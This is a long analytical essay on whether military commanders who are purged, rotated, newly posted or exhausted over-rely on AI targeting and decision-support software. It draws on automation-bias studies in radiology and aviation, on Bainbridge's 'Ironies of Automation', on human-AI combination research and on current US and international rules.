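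Two dozen officers are about 3 per cent of 831. If generals changed posts every three years, rotation alone would bring newcomers to about 280 posts a year, so the dismissals have added few newcomers. The Army may still have lost unusually relevant knowledge. General Christopher Donahue, whom Hegseth forced to retire early, had been working on a drone battalion that was supposed to apply lessons from Ukraine, and an Army official told CBS News that the Army is phasing out the battalion. General David Hodne, who led the command responsible for the Army's training and modernisation, lost his post at about the same time as George. A source told CBS that Dan Driscoll, who resigned as Army secretary, had worried that Hegseth had pushed out many of the generals leading that modernisation.

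Generals at this level influence what the Army buys, how it trains and how much authority it gives its machines, so losing them could change how much the Army relies on machine judgement years later, much as guidance from Army headquarters shaped how Patriot crews behaved in 2003. They don't approve strikes on individual vehicles. George was removed about five weeks after the strike on the school at Minab, so his removal cannot have contributed to it.

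### China's emptied commission

China has lost far more of its top command. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, has seven seats. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping filled the six seats besides his own in 2022 and had lost five of those appointees by January 2026. That month the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two members with substantial operational experience. The only remaining members are Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

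Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, also cites an estimate that permanent appointees hold barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts and that interim ones hold nearly half. He argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee, and that he seemed willing to leave it as it was. The committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, the party's top governing body, but according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) he was still the commission's only member besides Xi. The same meeting confirmed penalties against 34 senior civilian and military figures, by the count in Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*

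CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reports that, below the commission, newly promoted full generals have taken over key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appear to hold many other senior posts. UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum* reports that South China Morning Post journalists identified likely leaders of the five regional commands from the insignia that generals wore at the October meeting, but could not tell whether the appointments were permanent. It also reports that about 30 generals have come under investigation since 2023 and another nine have disappeared from public view.

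An acting commander who hopes to keep the job may be reluctant to overrule software that headquarters has approved. He could just as well refuse to delegate anything to it if one bad mistake would end his career, and researchers cannot tell from vacancy figures which he does.

### Machine command in China

Lim argues that the purges reflect Xi's distrust of human commanders, and that AI reflects his hope that machines can compensate for them. This is a more careful claim than that Xi dismissed his generals and then turned to machines to replace them. Lim cites an analysis of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who think the leadership may use decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Before the removals of January 2026, Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*,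 had suggested that continued corruption among senior officers could lead Xi to seek AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty. She also wrote that Chinese researchers considered such command a long way off because they lacked trustworthy data and skilled people.

China's military AI programme began well before the recent purges. The PLA Daily, the commission's newspaper, published 967 articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned AI and 40 proposed using it in military decisions. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* suggests that China, which has not fought a major war since 1979, hopes simulation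 can substitute for combat experience. This motive predates the purges and would exist without them. The purges may have made it more urgent, but the newspaper counts don't establish that.

The best-known Chinese experiment in machine command is a "virtual commander" at the Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that a team led by senior engineer Jia Chenxing modelled it on human military leaders, including their experience, personality and flaws. It has supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the armed forces, and the team confines it to the laboratory. China forbids AI to lead its forces, and only the Central Military Commission may mobilise them.

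A simulated general is useful when real ones are scarce, because it can play the same battle as often as researchers like. In principle, it could also preserve some of the judgement of generals who have left, along with their mistakes. This gives it no authority over real troops, but officers who practise with such a program for years might trust similar software more readily in a war.

Writers in the PLA Daily insist that a human must decide, usually arguing that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly leave the final decision, or the responsibility for it, to a human commander. Their share of all articles mentioning AI rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per cent. Lim searched an official newspaper by keyword, so his figures measure how often the institution repeats this position rather than what officers believe.

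Takagi found a wider range of views in the 2023 articles. Some writers expected AI to develop in three phases, from helping commanders to dominating battlefield decisions, and thought it had a good chance of surpassing most commanders. Others maintained that humans would always decide who wins a war. An officer could agree with both camps, believing that the machine judges better than he does and that he must still sign the order. Insisting on human responsibility would do little to stop him from relying too much on the machine, since he would have the authority to overrule it but would rarely see a reason to.

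Lim also argues that a purge can make the machine less accurate. An officer who has watched his superiors disappear has reason to exaggerate his unit's readiness, and software that draws on reports about readiness, supplies and personnel will then rely on the exaggerated reports. In late 2025 the commission issued new disciplinary rules that caution units against faking their readiness or inventing exercise results, so the leadership knows that some units falsify their reports. False reports have much less effect on targeting software that relies mainly on radar and cameras. For planning software, even a perfect handover might not help. If a commander truthfully tells her successor that the system is wrong one time in 20, and false reports then raise its error rate to one in 10, believing her will lead him to trust the system too much.

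### How experience affects reliance

If inexperience leads to overreliance, experienced people should follow wrong advice less often. The clearest test comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each X-ray came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

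| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice misled radiologists at every level of experience, but when given it, the most experienced were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the study's AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to AI rather than how they use a real product. The simulated AI was also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which gave an attentive radiologist more chances to become suspicious than a commander would have with software that was right 95 per cent of the time.

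*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment with commercial software. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with the software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Where the software had wrongly marked a harmless feature, the three least experienced radiologists rated the spot as certainly clear in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. The three most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings with or without it.

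The same software helped the beginners most. They found 69 per cent of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the experienced readers had little room to improve. Keeping targeting software away from new officers could therefore do more harm than good, although three readers in each group are too few for firm conclusions. Two of the nine radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding by the software even when they doubted it, because of possible legal trouble. A competent new commander could feel the same pressure.

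These studies measured years in the profession, while the turnover argument is mainly about time spent with one system. Everyone in Dratsch's experiment was new to the supposed AI, so the experienced radiologists resisted it better because of their skill at reading mammograms, not because they had seen it fail. A colonel who rotates into a brigade is in a similar position. She lacks her predecessor's knowledge of the software but still has 20 years' knowledge of what a launcher looks like. An officer promoted early to replace a dismissed or dead superior may lack both. The same number of vacancies could therefore do more harm after a purge or a heavy bombardment than after a normal rotation.

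Experience seems to have the opposite effect when the machine gives no warning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in the cockpit study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make omission errors. Perhaps they had learned to wait for an alert after years with reliable equipment. Someone who receives a wrong suggestion can check it against the picture, but a missing alert leaves nothing to check. If this explanation is right, a change of command could increase commission errors and reduce omission errors, and a study that counted only one kind would miss the change in the other. But the pilots and radiologists did such different jobs that the contrast may have another cause.

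None of these researchers compared the same headquarters before and after a change of command, and neither did Lushenko in his survey of officers or Horowitz and Kahn in their aircraft experiment. Their results therefore bear on the turnover argument only indirectly. Routine rotations would allow a fairer comparison than dismissals because they are usually scheduled in advance. After a dismissal, a rise in errors could also come from frightened staff or from whatever trouble led to the dismissal.

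### Wary newcomers and staffs that remember

A newly arrived officer may be the first person in years to ask why the headquarters trusts its software. She did not choose it, has no past success with it to defend, and may want to see it work before she relies on it. Memory can also mislead the officers who stay. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study, reports a senior radiologist’s warning that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older computer aids and might distrust AI because of them. An officer who remembers a poor system from ten years ago could likewise reject good advice from its replacement, which a newcomer might judge more fairly.

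A change of commander also leaves other staff in place. When George left, General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, became acting chief. In a brigade, the deputy, the intelligence officer and the sergeants who run the software may all have been there when it misidentified a lorry as a launcher. The earlier calculation suggests that at least one of them will probably still be there a year later, unless they all leave together.

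Officers who remember the software's mistakes have to mention them, and the new commander has to listen. An officer on the Vincennes called out that the approaching aircraft might be commercial, and the ship fired anyway. Dismissals could make people less willing to speak. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse lost his post as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency after news outlets reported its early finding that American strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, which contradicted Trump's public claims. Whatever the reason for his removal, an intelligence officer could conclude that unwelcome assessments harm careers. She might then keep quiet about the software's mistakes when a new commander seems pleased with it.

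## How to divide decisions between commander and machine

When a new brigade commander takes over, someone has already decided which parts of a strike decision the machine handles and which parts are left to her. She must work within that division whether she is rested or exhausted.

### Fitts's list and the levels of automation

The oldest scheme gives each task to whichever does it better, person or machine. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951), a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts listed the strengths of each. People were better at noticing faint signals, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting fast, repeating routine work, calculating and doing many things at once. Designers concluded that they should automate whatever machines do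 better and leave the rest to people.

Fitts's 1951 list is partly out of date. It would have given the drone video to the intelligence officer because people were better at recognising shapes, but software now does much of that work. The list also compares machines with people at their best. It leaves improvisation and judgement to the commander, the abilities that suffer most when she is short of sleep.

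In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a human and a computer. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them down, at level 4 it suggests one, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 it acts first and reports less to the human at each level, until at level 10 it decides and acts without any human involvement.

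Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can pick a different level of automation for each stage, which a single number for the whole task would hide. A headquarters could let software gather and sort nearly all the information while leaving the choice of target to an officer. The researchers also warned that automation changes what people do and can give them new work coordinating with the machine.

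### Bainbridge's objection

Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plants, thought that assigning each task to whichever of human or machine does it better missed the main problem. In *Ironies of Automation*, she wrote that designers who distrust operators automate whatever they can. The operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones. Operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The plant is then behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual, but the operators' skill has faded because they have been watching instead of working.

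Monitoring a machine is hard too. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can pay proper attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She also concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it decides faster and better than the operator, who then cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

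Bainbridge's objection fits some military work better than others. When an officer approves five recommendations an hour, each one prompts her to look at the screen. The half-hour limit applies more to a launcher that the software never marks, because nothing prompts her to look for it. Lost practice is a danger in both cases. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An intelligence officer who spent ten years finding launchers in photographs can tell when software has mislabelled a lorry, but a successor who learned the job by approving labels may not be able to.

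### One strike under four arrangements

The vehicle under the trees could reach the commander in several ways, and each asks something different of her.

In the most cautious arrangement, the software only sorts information. It puts the vehicle on the map with the drone images, the radio intercepts and the sentry's report, but doesn't label it or recommend anything. The commander and her staff must recognise the vehicle themselves and notice whether the reports conflict, which is difficult after two nights awake. If she fears blame, she may put off the decision until the launcher has gone, because she has no recommendation to point to. A newcomer who has spent 20 years around artillery is in a fairly good position, because she can rely on her knowledge of launchers. She still needs to know what the software leaves out, because a sorted picture can mislead her as the triage trap does.

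Software that recommends a strike saves the commander time but gives her an answer before she has formed her own. When she is tired, she has to keep looking for evidence against the software's label for the target, even after finding evidence for it. If she worries about blame, she still has to refuse the strike when the evidence is poor and write down why, although approving it would be easier to defend. If she is new to the post, she has to find out where the software tends to go wrong, perhaps by asking the sergeant who runs it.

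An experiment on pilots gives some support to leaving weapon release to a human. In *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi Automated Human Machine System Performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found and identified the target but they controlled weapon release than they did under full automation. The paper recommends, for performance rather than moral reasons, that pilots keep control of the final release. But faster monitoring in a simulated flight does not show that pilots would refuse to fire on a wrong target.

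A third arrangement lets the software fire after a minute unless the commander vetoes the strike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it proposes 40 strikes before dawn and two are wrong. The commander is half asleep and reviews only 30 in time. She catches half the errors in those 30 and never vetoes a correct recommendation. On average, the results are as follows.

| | Nothing fires without her approval | The software fires unless she vetoes |
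|---|---|---|
| Launchers hit | 28.5 | 38 |
| Launchers missed | 9.5 | 0 |
| Wrong strikes | 0.75 | 1.25 |

A commander's inattention lets launchers escape when her approval is required, and causes extra wrong strikes when she has only a veto. With software this accurate, the veto arrangement does worse overall only if a wrong strike is more than 19 times as bad as a missed launcher. If 16 of the 40 proposals are wrong, the veto arrangement adds four wrong strikes and six hits compared with requiring approval, so it does worse once a wrong strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed launcher. A commander with a veto therefore needs to notice when the software becomes less accurate, which is harder when she is short of sleep. If she fears blame, she must treat not responding as a decision of her own, and a newcomer has to know that the countdown exists. Letting the countdown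 run out without reading the proposal would also be hard to reconcile with the legal duty to verify targets.

In the last arrangement, the evening order, the software acts within limits the commander sets beforehand. She might allow fire only on launchers identified with high confidence, in one valley, at least 300 metres from any building, with no more than ten strikes, until six in the morning. The vehicle beside the farm falls outside those limits, so the software has to wake her.

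The best argument for this arrangement is that the commander does most of her thinking before she is exhausted. She must foresee how the night could go wrong, and withdraw the order if refugees enter the valley. A commander who fears blame must put in writing how many mistaken strikes she expects, and a newcomer should keep the software's limits narrow until she has seen its record. Somebody also has to remember that the order is in force, which the tactical director in Iraq apparently forgot when he brought the Patriot launchers to ready.

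A commander who has just been woken may not know enough about the situation to decide well. Bainbridge noted that plant operators keep in mind a picture of what the process is doing and will do next, and that this picture takes time to build. Someone who must act immediately after taking over has only minimal information. A commander woken with eight minutes left may therefore judge the vehicle beside the farm worse than a deputy who has followed the valley all night, so the order should also specify who decides the cases it excludes.

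### Whether final approval secures judgement

Many officers believe that a human must make the decision to kill, however good the machine is. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, draws on his own mistake to argue this. In August 2009 he led a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. With his authorisation, they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

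Ramos thinks that software comparing the sensors and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, so he isn't against machine advice. But he objects to letting the machine decide in close combat on the ground, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less for them to misidentify.

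His story clearly shows that someone took responsibility, but it is weaker evidence that human approval prevents mistakes. He was an experienced leader with trusted observers, and he still approved the wrong shot after 20 hours. The observers agreed with one another, and he had no source that could contradict them. A machine trained to look for the same signs might have agreed with them too.

Others reply that approval can be a formality. Kahn argues that the features that make AI useful to commanders, such as reducing mental load and processing large amounts of sensor data, also encourage them to hand over judgement inappropriately. Bainbridge's impossible task is an older version of the same argument. An officer with 20 seconds, one label and a quota can press a button without judging anything, so the number of strikes that humans approved reveals little about how much judgement they used.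 The objection is much weaker if she has the time, evidence and authority to refuse, which makes it an argument about working conditions.

A third position is that machines should decide more because strained people make mistakes too. For some tasks, nobody seriously disputes this. Bainbridge wrote that a reliable automatic response is necessary when a failure develops within seconds. She added that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Intercepting a ballistic missile is similar. For slower decisions, the argument depends on whether a human who can overrule a machine does better than the machine alone.

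Suppose the software identifies 95 vehicles in 100 correctly, an officer working alone identifies 80, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 23 vehicles, and the software will be correct on 19 of those. To improve on simply following the software, she has to pick the right side in more than 83 per cent of the disagreements. If tiredness reduces her accuracy to 70 per cent, that threshold rises to 89 per cent. If her accuracy stays at 80 per cent but the software's falls to 75 per cent in unfamiliar country, the threshold is 43 per cent, and her right to overrule the software becomes valuable.

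### What experiments on human-AI combinations found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

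The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, working together raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone, but when the AI was better, it lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Share correct | People alone | AI alone | Together |
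|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. The hotel figures fit this. If the errors were independent, the people and the AI would have disagreed on 48 reviews in 100, and about 60 per cent of the final answers on those reviews would have been right. Always siding with the AI would have been right on 69 per cent of them.

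The result supports keeping human approval where officers are better than the software and questioning the need for it where they are worse. It does not justify removing the officer from strike decisions. Most of the tasks were laboratory decisions among fixed options, and the researchers knew how accurate the AI was on those cases, which a commander usually does not. The results also varied widely between experiments, and accuracy does not determine who should answer for a death.

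People made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems studied. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the parts of the task between people and the AI beforehand, as Fitts, and later Parasuraman and colleagues, envisaged. Those three experiments showed an average gain of 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. Researchers have spent much more effort on how a machine should present its advice than on which parts of a decision it should make.

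People and AI working together did better at creating something than at choosing between options. When creating something, they averaged a gain of 0.19 over the better of the two working alone, although this could be chance. Vaccaro and colleagues think the AI helps by filling in the routine parts. A tired staff may therefore gain more from software that drafts the movement tables for an attack than from software that submits targets for the commander's approval.

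### Training people on the machine's failures

The Berlin group behind the sleep experiment also tested what happens when people see the machine fail early. In *Misuse of Automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey warned 88 engineering students that a diagnostic aid could be wrong, then had them use it in the space-capsule simulation. Half got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, after five or 20 correct diagnoses, everyone got a wrong one.

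Two of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had only received the warning. By an exact test, a gap this wide would occur about one time in 20 if the early failure had no effect. The students who had seen a failure also kept checking more thoroughly, although their trust in the aid partly recovered. A newly posted commander could get the same experience in an afternoon if her staff showed her a real case in which the software had mistaken a lorry for a launcher.

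Eleven students made the error, and five of them had opened every reading they needed to catch it. Four of those five seem to have looked without taking in what they saw. A rule requiring students to open the readings, like a rule that officers must open the drone image before approving a strike, would not have helped these five.

Seeing one kind of failure does not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained some students with an aid that twice failed to raise an alarm, and only told the others that failures could happen. When the aid later missed a fault, 18 per cent of the first group overlooked it, compared with 80 per cent of the second. The second group learned from this, and only 22 per cent overlooked the next fault the aid missed. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 per cent of all the students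 followed it, regardless of their training.

Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier study by their group found the reverse. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not watch more closely when the aid raised no alarm. A commander's training would therefore need to include both kinds of error, such as a lorry that the software labels as a launcher and a launcher that it fails to mark. The figures for missed alarms are rough because there were only 23 students.

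In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. The Berlin experiments do not really contradict them. Many students who were only warned still followed wrong advice, and the early failure reduced errors without eliminating them. Each experiment also tested people on the same day they were trained, so it is unknown whether the lesson would last through six months in a post where the software is nearly always right.

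Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust it. She preferred to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or give them simulator practice. A brigade could similarly have its intelligence section classify a few vehicles each night with the labels hidden. This would maintain the section's skill without introducing errors into the software it relies on for real strikes.

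### Other remedies

Writing down a judgement before seeing the machine's advice has a mixed record as a safeguard. It seemed to protect people against time pressure when they screened luggage. But participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments also committed to a judgement first, and they still usually gave way when the robot's judgement differed. The AI's estimates also swayed the pathologists, who had judged every image before seeing them. Deciding first probably helps most when the officer already has good evidence. It also leaves a record of her disagreement, which could protect her if she refuses the strike.

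Explanations of AI recommendations have disappointed many researchers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The Israeli personnel who tested a replica targeting system became less averse to it when its recommendations came with explanations. That helps if the recommendation is right, but a fluent explanation of a wrong one can do harm. An explanation is most useful when it exposes a mistake, for example by showing that the software relied on the netting and ignored the wheels.

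Prompts that make people argue with the machine look more promising. A 2026 doctoral dissertation on military cyber-intelligence work compared three such prompts in an experiment with 156 participants. The prompts asked participants adversarial questions, had them generate alternative scenarios, or helped them reason about probabilities. Adversarial questioning worked best. It raised decision accuracy by 13 percentage points over no prompt, and the effect was larger when the evidence was ambiguous. In 50 exercises between attackers and defenders, analysts working with AI also scored 0.71 on detection, against 0.46 for analysts alone and 0.39 for AI alone. This agrees with the finding that people and machines do well together where people are better than the machine.

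Thirteen points is a large gain for such a simple prompt, so other researchers should try to repeat the result before armed forces depend on it. The prompt would have to work at four in the morning on an officer's hundredth target. A question such as "what would this look like if it were a farm lorry?" takes effort to answer, and exhausted officers may start answering it mechanically, just as Bainbridge said operators can write down numbers in a log without noticing what they are.

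### Rest, handover and pace

The remedies aimed most directly at strain have the least supporting evidence. None of the experiments on decision aids compared a headquarters that enforced rest with one that did not. Since the Berlin students did not defer more at night, the case for a rest rule depends on other harms from sleep loss, such as poor planning. It would make sense to protect officers' sleep before they set confidence thresholds or sign standing orders, because a mistake in either recurs all night.

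Bainbridge observed that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A commander taking over a brigade needs longer. Operators carry predictions and unfinished decisions in their heads as well as facts, so a useful handover briefing would include what the outgoing commander expects the software to get wrong next week. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a briefing reduces a newcomer's errors.

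CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends several measures that would help with turnover. Operators of decision-support systems would train on the systems' limits, and those involved in lethal operations would pass an examination. Units would renew their certification regularly, and a designated officer would record the system's flaws and its users' mistakes. This record could preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when staff leave. The proposals are sensible and borrow from existing safety programmes, but CSET's recommendation is not evidence that they reduce overreliance.

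The argument for limiting the pace of recommendations is stronger, though it has not been tested directly. Bainbridge reasoned that if a human must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a pace the human can follow, even if that is less efficient. Suppose a proper check takes six minutes and the software sends 15 recommendations an hour. One officer can check ten an hour, so after four hours 20 are waiting. She then has to let targets go, call for help or stop checking properly. A limit of ten an hour would make her superiors choose between more staff and fewer strikes, instead of leaving her to deal with the shortage of time. The Berlin students were slower at night, so the limit should be lower then.

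Limiting how quickly officers can approve strikes will let some launchers escape. Commanders could reduce these losses by applying the limit only to strikes near buildings. An experiment could give officers the same targets with and without a limit and count both the launchers that escape and the mistaken strikes.

### What the rules require of the human

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. Those who authorise or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and their rules of engagement. Senior officials must generally review weapons that select their own targets, with exceptions such as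 some supervised defences against sudden attack. The directive concerns weapons, so it offers little guidance to an officer whose software only ranks targets for her to approve.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers such software too. States that endorse it say people who use or approve military AI should be trained well enough to understand its limits, judge it in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding, and each state decides what the training covers.

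The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mainly aims to make the armed forces adopt AI faster. It treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that do not behave quite as intended. It does not explain how thoroughly an officer should check a machine's recommendation.

At the United Nations, a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons has been negotiating a text that includes measures to reduce automation bias among operators. The text is still a draft and creates no duties, so commanders are still bound by the older duty to verify targets.

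These documents call for judgement, care and training, but they do not specify how long a check should take, how much sleep an officer needs before she signs a standing order, or how often she should see the software fail. A headquarters could send every officer on a course, record an approval for every strike and still allow her only 20 seconds for each target, because the documents leave the people who set the pace to decide how much time is enough.
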